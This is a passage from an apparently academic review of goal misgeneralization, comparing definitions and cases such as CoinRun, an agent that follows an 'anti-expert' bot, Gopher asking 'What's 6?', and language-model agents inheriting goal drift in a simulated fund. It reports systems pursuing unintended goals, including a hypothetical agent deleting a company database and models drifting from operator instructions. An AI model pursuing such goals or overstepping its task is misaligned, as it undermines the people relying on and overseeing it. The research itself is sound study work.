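$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

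A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there.

The definition was checked in a small grid world, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. The middle columns show the negative log-probability of the behaviour, so a lower number means a better explanation.

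| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorised one path, moves randomly elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test sorted all four correctly, but its results depend on the list of possible goals. It might classify an agent that patrolled a corridor perfectly as a device, because no single goal square explains the agent's route. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

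### What a little tuning can reveal

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be able to do the intended task. Their definition has three parts:

- A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting a prompt or training on a little data.
- Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does that task well, with no tuning.
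- Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

Suppose a CoinRun agent never learned to jump high enough to reach a coin on a ledge, and ran on to the end of the level. Under the agent-and-device definition, this would count as goal misgeneralization. Under the definition discussed here, it would count only if a little tuning taught the agent to make the jump.

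It is hard to decide what counts as quick tuning. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and they describe quick tuning as "a thorny question" even in a toy example, where an assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. The assistant scores each flight using weights for its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. They count direct changes to these three weights as quick tuning. The assistant can then choose the most expensive flight but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, since it has no feature for that. A large network has no such short list of settings, so whether it counts as capable may depend on how much data and which tuning method the tester allows.

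The same example shows that many goals can fit the same behaviour. In both training examples the customer picked a non-stop night flight. The customer's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, but weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain the choices equally well. An assistant that learns the second set prefers expensive night flights, and in the test it books the worst flight on offer. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals may fit a model's behaviour. Their definition requires only that at least one goal fits and that the intended goal does not.

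More tests can narrow down which goal an agent is pursuing. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

### A fault in the world model or the reward model

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the same two categories, incompetence and competent pursuit of an unintended goal. It illustrates them with an agent that plans using two learned models. The transition model $p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ predicts the next state from the last state and action, and the reward model $p(r_t\mid s_t)$ predicts the reward for each state.

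If the transition model is wrong, the agent's plans don't have the effects it predicts, and improving the model would probably help. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the transition model can make things worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. An engineer who mistook a biased reward model for a faulty transition model could therefore increase the harm while trying to repair the agent.

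Many agents are a single network with no separate models to inspect. For these, Ngo and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They leave open how far existing networks do this. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a partial way to inspect such agents. It proves that an agent able to achieve long sequences of goals must have learned an accurate world model, and that an algorithm can recover this model from the agent's policy. The guarantee is trivial for agents that reach only one-step goals. Recovering a world model also doesn't reveal which outcomes an agent favours when left to itself.

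### Wrong goals without search

A system can pursue the wrong goal without being a mesa-optimizer. For example, a program might land a spacecraft using a collection of rules, one for each situation. If the landing pad was always red in training, the rules might determine which thrusters to fire based on where the red ground is. If the pad is then grey and there is a patch of red rock nearby, the program could land skilfully on the rock without ever comparing two plans.

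Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both state that goal misgeneralization can occur without internal search, and their definitions refer only to behaviour and to what tuning can change. Some researchers doubt that a very capable agent could work without search. If they are right, the wrong goals of more advanced systems may usually involve search, but a system's behaviour in CoinRun is not evidence that it searches.

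### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone never determines a goal. They were studying how to infer what people want, but the argument applies to any agent. They split a policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. A planner is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.

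The CoinRun agent's behaviour therefore fits all of these descriptions equally well:

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner |
|---|---|
| Reach the end of the level | Chooses the best plan |
| Stay away from the end of the level | Chooses the worst plan |
| Get the coin | Runs right whatever the goal |
| None | Runs right whatever the goal |

Watching the agent in more levels doesn't help, because each planner can be adjusted to fit whatever the agent does next. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the description. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the second description is hardly longer than the first. A description with no goal needs little more than the policy itself, and is among the shortest possible. They also argue, without a proof,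 that a realistic account of a person would be longer, because it must specify the strength of each of the person's biases.

They conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Tests for goal misgeneralization do this implicitly, by treating a system that does very well at some simple task as pursuing that task. A comment on Mikulik's post proposes measuring capability by inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour in the new setting, then counting the training steps a new system needs to do as well on it. This also depends on a normative assumption, because inferring the reward function requires assuming some degree of competence before measuring it.

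One reply is that the same argument would make the laws of physics unknowable, since countless odd combinations of laws and initial conditions would fit the same observations, and few people accept that conclusion. But a physicist has reason to think that there are real laws to find, whereas a person or a network may contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function.

A more practical reply is that engineers can use evidence besides behaviour. They know how they trained an agent, and they can examine its network and retrain it. The CoinRun agents had a critic, a component that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. This supports the view that the agent had not learned to value coins. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the permeable wall, while the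 agent always ran through it, so the critic and the agent's behaviour suggested two different wrong goals.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly made the definitions more precise by describing the training environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse whose cheese is nearly always in the corner of a maze. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (go to the corner) is also optimal for the true goal (go to the cheese). It is "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than a set amount.

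Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops within 0.01 of the best average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may produce this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that minimising the *largest* expected regret over all levels rules out such a policy, provided training comes close enough to the optimum. The guarantee requires a reliable reward and the ability to train on the distinguishing levels. It doesn't require anyone to diagnose the failure, because a policy with low regret on every level is neither incompetent nor misdirected.

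In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define goal misgeneralization more strictly. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for the training objective in every training distribution, but in new distributions it is optimal for another objective and very far from optimal for the original. Training is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. They prove that if training is ambiguous and the training method doesn't favor any one of the agents that are optimal in training, it may produce an agent with the wrong goal, but they don't show how likely this is. Few trained networks are optimal at anything, so the definition describes an ideal case.

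Their framework keeps an agent's beliefs about its environment separate from its objective. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show why this matters even if the objective is known. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In its training data, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit the training data exactly, but they disagree about these patients:

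| | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 20% | 80% |
| Other model | 80% | 40% |

Two systems with the same training record and the same goal of helping patients could therefore prescribe opposite treatments. If the first model is true, a system that relies on the second will give patients the treatment that usually fails. An observer might wrongly suspect that the system has a bad goal.

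Other recent papers also find the boundary hard to draw from an agent's actions. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets, and argues that false beliefs about which targets are reachable contribute to both kinds of failure. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that deletes a company's database while fixing a full disk. The framework classes the deletion as misuse of a capability if the agent was still trying to free up space, and as task drift if its objective had become destroying data.

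### When the goal is itself a belief

A meta-trained agent has to work out from experience what its current task is, so its belief about the task guides much of the behavior that a fixed goal guides in CoinRun. For example, the agent trained on goals in the right-hand quarter of the circle keeps walking right when the goal is on the left. It may be looking for the goal in the wrong place, or its goal may be to go right.

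The tests disagree about this agent. Its steady walk to the right looks goal-directed but earns little reward, so the agent-and-device test would probably report a wrong goal. For RL², the tuning test instead suggests a loss of capability, because Xiong and colleagues found that retraining it on a new quarter was usually slower than training from scratch. In an agent with separate models, the goal's position would belong to the reward model, so the criterion of Ngo and colleagues would class a mistake about it as a wrong goal. But someone who looks for their keys in the wrong room still wants to find them, so a mistake about the goal's position may not mean that the agent has the wrong goal.

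Probabilities and values can also trade off exactly. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the reward that strategy $\pi$ earns on average in task $\theta$. For any positive numbers $c(\theta)$,

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,V_\theta(\pi)=\sum_\theta \big[c(\theta)P(\theta)\big]\,\frac{V_\theta(\pi)}{c(\theta)}.$$

If the numbers in square brackets sum to one, they are a different prior. Suppose one agent thinks the goal is on the right with probability 0.9 and assigns a value of 1 to finding it on either side. Another gives each side a probability of 0.5, but values a goal on the right at 1.8 and one on the left at 0.2. Searching the right is worth 0.9 to both agents, and searching the left is worth 0.1. The equation holds for whole strategies, including how an agent explores and responds to evidence, so the two agents would rank every strategy the same way. In the extreme case, an agent whose prior rules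 out goals on the left makes the same choices as one that knows they are possible but doesn't care about reaching them.

Telling an agent where the goal is would, in some cases, help distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief. An agent whose goal is to go right would ignore the information, while one with a false belief about the goal's location should turn round. But the agent that values left-hand goals at 0.2 would turn round too, since 0.2 is better than nothing. A network that had never received such information might also ignore it, because the network had not learned to use it.

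VariBAD's reward predictions are more direct evidence of what it expects, though its policy may not use them as intended. Correcting a mistaken belief can also reveal a wrong goal that the belief had hidden. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well while it believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and stops once it learns otherwise.

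## Have meta-learned learners competently pursued the wrong goal?

The clearest candidate is an agent that learned to follow an expert through a 3D world. It keeps following even when its partner is always wrong, and loses points as a result. It moves skilfully throughout, so it hasn't simply broken down. It is harder to tell whether it has the wrong goal or a false belief about its task, and the same doubt applies to several of the failures described so far.

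### The agent that followed an anti-expert

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained the agent on a game with coloured spheres scattered over rough ground. The spheres have a hidden circular order, which changes each episode. A player gains 1 point for entering the next sphere in the order, in either direction, and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere a player enters always earns a point, and after a mistake the player starts again from the sphere it just entered. A player can discover the order by trial and error or by watching someone who knows it.

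In training, a scripted bot that had been given the route around the ring led the way, disappearing and reappearing at random. The agent earned points only for its own visits, not for staying near the bot, although an extra training signal trained its memory to track the bot's position. Like RL², the agent has fixed weights after training, a recurrent memory and its own reward as an input. It learned to imitate the bot faithfully. In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit it made went in the direction the bot had shown, though the opposite direction would have earned just as many points.

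Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 episodes with each kind of partner, in worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres. With the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert itself. With the anti-expert, it followed the wrong path and ended with a significantly negative score, far worse than the 0 or 1 usually scored by standing still or acting randomly. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the expert averages 23.5 points in a flat world of the same size. An agent that entered spheres at that pace but always in the wrong order would finish near −20.

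The agent had enough information to do much better. Five spheres can form 12 different rings. A penalty for going from one sphere to another shows that they are not neighbours, which leaves six rings. If the anti-expert keeps moving to spheres it hasn't visited, a second penalty leaves two rings and a third leaves only the right one. An ideal learner that knew the rules and didn't trust the anti-expert could stop losing points after three mistakes.

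The table lists other tests of the same agent. The first four rows each describe a single recorded episode. The test in which the bot changes its order comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022).

| Test | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No bot | Fails to solve the task |
| Bot shows the right order, then leaves | Continues in the right order |
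| Bot shows the right order, then a wrong one | Follows the bot into the wrong order |
| Bot shows a wrong order, then leaves | Continues in the wrong order |
| Agent's view flipped vertically | Gets stuck near the top of the map |

Shah and colleagues classify the last result as a loss of capability, because the agent no longer does anything coherent. They classify the anti-expert result as goal misgeneralization.

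*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's goal as following the bot. That doesn't explain why the agent repeats the wrong order after the bot has left, when there is nobody to follow. Its goal might be to reproduce whatever the bot demonstrated. Or it might be trying to score points and believe that the demonstrated order is the right one.

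The agent would have to hold the false belief very firmly, because it still followed the bot when the bot switched to a wrong order, even though it had already earned points from the right one. But it had met only near-perfect experts in training, which gave it little reason to do anything else. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore find the failure, which they call "objective misgeneralisation", unsurprising. If the agent's prior rules out mistaken bots, being penalised while following one is another case that Bayes' rule doesn't cover.

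### Could the agent have done the intended task?

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent can do the intended task, perhaps after a little tuning. When paired with an anti-expert, the agent is meant to work out the ring by experiment. It can't do this even when alone, so its failure may partly reflect a skill it never learned.

Other training runs suggest that the final agent could have learned to experiment. In a small, empty world with four spheres, an agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember the order, and finally to test orders for itself. An agent trained without a bot learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Following the bot therefore seems to be a good starting point for learning to experiment, which supports calling the final agent capable. However, nobody has reported how much extra training it would need.

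The training curriculum helps explain why the final agent stayed dependent. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent gained from the bot with

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score, and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, absent throughout, and present for only the first half. The measure is about 0.75 for an agent that follows the bot perfectly but remembers nothing, about 1 for one that also remembers, and about 0 for one that does equally well without the bot.

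The curriculum widened the range of worlds when this score rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when the score fell below 0.75. In the earlier version of the paper, larger worlds alone kept the agent from reaching the stage where it experiments for itself. So the training tasks became more varied in size, terrain and obstacles while the agent kept relying on the bot. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest adding bots that make mistakes or have different objectives, so an agent learns whom to copy.

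### "What's 6?"

A language model made a similar mistake with simple sums. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt about a computer that asks for the values of any unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. The prompt included ten example dialogues, in which each expression contained exactly two unknowns and the computer asked for both before answering.

The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number of unknowns. Gopher handled one and three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied "6".

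Sums without unknowns must have been common in Gopher's pretraining text. They were new only relative to the ten examples in the prompt, so the shift is between those examples and the query.

The examples fit several rules, such as asking for each unknown, always asking two questions, or asking at least one question before answering. Gopher's success with one and three unknowns rules out always asking two. The written instructions favour asking only for unknowns, but Gopher asked a question even when there were no unknowns. Shah and colleagues conclude that its goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

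Gopher may instead have had a false belief about the dialogue. It was pretrained to predict text, and in all ten examples the computer began with a question. If Gopher expected the next dialogue to begin the same way, it was still pursuing its training objective but had inferred the wrong rule from the examples.

Gopher also made ordinary mistakes. When evaluating 6 + *u*, with *u* equal to −4, it asked the right question but then answered −4 instead of 2. This was an arithmetic error, and we don't need to suppose that Gopher was pursuing the wrong goal to explain it.

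These cases don't show how common such failures are. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* explains that the researchers designed the Gopher test after wondering whether a model might come to value gathering information for its own sake, and that the test worked immediately. They abandoned other ideas, including one in which they expected a model that had learned to summarise news to invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but this looked more like odd behaviour than competent pursuit of a goal. The anti-expert failure, by contrast, took no special effort to produce.

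### Inheriting another model's goal

More recent language models can also pick up a goal from the actions in their context. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tests this with a simulated investment fund. The model is instructed to pursue either profit or lower emissions, while other messages push it towards the opposite goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran this simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Their drift score is 0 if the whole budget is in stocks that serve the assigned goal and 1 if it is all in stocks that serve the other.

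When the newer models managed the fund from the start, they kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from that goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the profit goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to act on it.

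The instructions were still in the context, so these models could have identified the goal from them. A more explicit prompt helped separate the possible causes. It stated that the model had to use its entire budget, including the money in stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini had done poorly with the vaguer prompt but consistently followed the goal with the explicit one, which suggests that it had misinterpreted the task. Most of the other models improved only slightly or not at all.

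In another experiment, Menon and colleagues told the models to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. In one version, the models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch was due. Most recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the old environmental ones. The score covers the whole fund, so a model with 60% of its money in old stocks would score 0.6 even if all its new purchases fit the new goal. The researchers count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but it looks more like a failure to complete the switch than the pursuit of lower emissions.

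How well a model obeyed its system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, did not reliably predict whether it resisted drift. Menon and colleagues tested whether models drifted because they gave too little weight to the system prompt by following it with a user message that demanded the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B obeyed it the next most often. Yet Qwen3-235B was among the models that continued GPT-4o-mini's drift.

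Copying is a more likely cause of the drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* replaced a model's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, and drift increased with the number of these sentences. But a model that copies nonsense can't use the trading tools, so it would get the maximum drift score even if it had only lost its competence and not acquired a new goal. A drift score can therefore mix lost competence with pursuit of a new goal, and we can separate them only by looking at the model's actions.

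### Sorting the failures

Langosco and colleagues define this kind of failure by different criteria from Shah and colleagues. Another approach is to identify what the learner got wrong. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding its reward function. Nobody has run the formal tests on most of these cases, so many of the entries are judgements.

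| Failure | Does it look goal-directed? | Would brief tuning fix it? | What is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the anti-expert | Yes | Unknown | Which spheres pay |
| Getting stuck with a flipped view | No | Unknown | How to read the sensors |
| Searching only old goal locations | Yes | Often not | Where the reward is |
| Settling on the worse bandit arm | Unclear | Yes | How often arms can pay |
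| Keeping regression predictions near the training tasks | Hard to apply | Unknown | Which coefficients are possible |
| Making arithmetic errors on negative rewards | No | Probably | How to calculate the scores |
| Asking "What's 6?" | Yes | Probably | When to ask |

The arithmetic errors are the easiest to classify. Chen and colleagues' model did better when they added 1 to every reward. This doesn't change which arm is best, so the model's failure was a loss of capability.

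It is less clear whether the regression models competently pursued the wrong goal. An ideal learner that settled on the nearest vector in its training cap would be competently solving the wrong problem. But Goddard and colleagues' narrowest specialist did poorly on long prompts even inside its own cap, so limited capability explains at least part of its failure.

The definitions differ most on the bandit agent that can get stuck on a 0.6 arm when a 0.8 arm is available. Its repeated pulls might reflect a goal or just a fixed habit, so comparing an agent with a device doesn't help much to classify it.

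Tuning it is easy. Its count of successes minus failures changes by 1 at a time, but for arms of 0.6 and 0.8 the right changes are

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}\approx 0.29\quad\text{after a success},\qquad \ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx -0.69\quad\text{after a failure}.$$

With these two numbers, the count falls by about 0.10 per pull on the 0.6 arm and rises by about 0.09 on the 0.8 arm, so the agent leaves the worse arm and eventually settles on the better one. The agent can therefore do the intended task after a very small change. Without the change, it does well at a different task, finding an arm that rewards it more than half the time and staying with it. This is goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues' definition.

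Yet we know that this agent always chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to its prior, so its goal is right. Its only mistake is believing that no arm can give a reward 60% or 80% of the time.

Looking for an error about the reward can also give different labels to what seems to be the same kind of mistake. The bandit agent and the world model that ignored an unfamiliar gate both seem to have settled on a familiar explanation that fitted most of the evidence. The bandit agent was wrong about rewards, which suggests a wrong goal, while the world model was wrong about how the environment works, which suggests a loss of capability. The label depends on whether the designer happened to put the unfamiliar feature in the rewards or in the effects of actions.

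### Tests for a false belief

One way to separate a false belief from a wrong goal is to correct the belief and leave the reward alone. This is simplest for an agent like VariBAD, which passes an explicit estimate of the task to its policy. Researchers could replace a wrong estimate with the right one and hold it fixed. If the agent then did the task, the estimate, not the policy, had caused the original failure. If it still failed, the result would be ambiguous, because the policy might never have learned to act on the correct estimate.

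The anti-expert case avoids much of this ambiguity, since the world and the right order are of a familiar kind. Researchers could copy the agent's memory from an episode in which an expert showed the right order, then start the agent with that memory in an identical world with an anti-expert. The recorded episodes suggest the agent would soon follow the anti-expert, so researchers would also have to find the part of the memory that stores the order and prevent the anti-expert from changing it. If the agent still followed the anti-expert, a false belief about the order couldn't be the whole explanation.

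Language models are easier to tell what their task is. Gopher's prompt already described when the computer should ask a question, but Gopher still produced the redundant one. A stronger test would state that the computer must answer at once if the expression contains no letters. An agent like the one in the sphere game would first have to learn what such a message means. Its training should include episodes in which the message gives the right order and no bot is present. Otherwise, the agent could learn to ignore the message and watch the bot.

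Brief fine-tuning can show whether an agent can readily learn a skill, but it may correct a false belief just as quickly as a wrong goal. Retraining only the part of the network that estimates the task would be more informative. Researchers could also train the sphere agent with a few anti-experts, then test it with a bot that starts well and goes wrong halfway through. Success would suggest that the agent had learned to judge its partner rather than just memorised a response to one kind of bad bot.

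A probe is a simple model used to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. Bhoopchand and colleagues used probes to find a neuron in the agent's memory that encodes whether the bot is present. Using another method, they found a neuron that is active while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere gives a reward. Neither neuron shows what reward the agent expects from the *next* sphere. If a probe showed that the agent expected a penalty from a sphere and it went there anyway, that would be evidence of a wrong goal. If the agent expected a point, a false belief would be more likely.

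Such a probe could easily mislead researchers, because the bot's next sphere always gave a reward in training. A probe trained on those episodes might appear to detect expected reward when it was detecting where the bot was going. Researchers would need to include episodes in which the agent makes mistakes on its own. They could also check the agent's estimate of future reward, though that estimate was an uncertain guide in CoinRun.

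### Is there a third kind of failure?

The bandit agent suggests a third class of failure, in which the learner misidentifies its task but otherwise acts competently. A failure would belong to this class if the learner forms a wrong estimate of its task, its actions suit the estimated task, and correcting the estimate alone would restore good performance.

The main argument for this class is that it helps us choose a remedy. Better information should help a learner that has misidentified its task, but not one with a wrong goal, and a learner that lacks a skill needs practice. The class also allows more precise predictions. For example, we can calculate how often the bandit agent gets stuck from its prior, but not from knowing only that its goal was "wrong".

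One objection is that identifying the task is itself a capability, perhaps the most important one for a meta-learned learner, so misidentifying the task would be ordinary incompetence. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* supports part of this argument. To judge whether a target is reachable, an agent has to understand what it can do and how it would get there, so better judgement improves its capabilities. But better judgement also makes the agent less likely to choose bad targets, which reduces goal misgeneralization.

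The objection is weaker for the bandit agent, which already draws the right conclusions from its prior and its evidence, so better inference wouldn't help it. It needs a different prior, and nothing in its training favoured one. Someone could still call the narrow prior a lack of capability, but that term would then cover both a learner that reasons badly and one that reasons perfectly from the prior it learned.

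The opposite objection is that a false belief and a wrong goal can lead to the same choices, as in the earlier example of goals on the left and right. A false belief that no evidence ever changes does the same damage as a wrong goal. For someone working alongside the sphere agent, it hardly matters whether the agent trusts the bot completely or just wants to copy it.

Changing the agent's internal estimate might answer this objection, but observing behaviour alone can't. The third class is therefore most useful for learners such as VariBAD, which keep the estimate separate from the policy. In RL², beliefs and habits may be so mixed together in the hidden state that correcting the estimate would also change the policy. The fourth condition would then have no clear meaning, and there might be no fact about whether the agent has a false belief or a wrong goal.

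The sphere agent falls in between. Its memory clearly stores the demonstrated order, because it can repeat the order after the bot leaves, and its movements fit that order. But nobody has corrected the stored order while an anti-expert was present, so the case for a false belief remains incomplete. Gopher's redundant question is even harder to classify, because a rule it inferred for the dialogue and a goal it adopted would produce the same words, and adding an example without unknowns could correct either.
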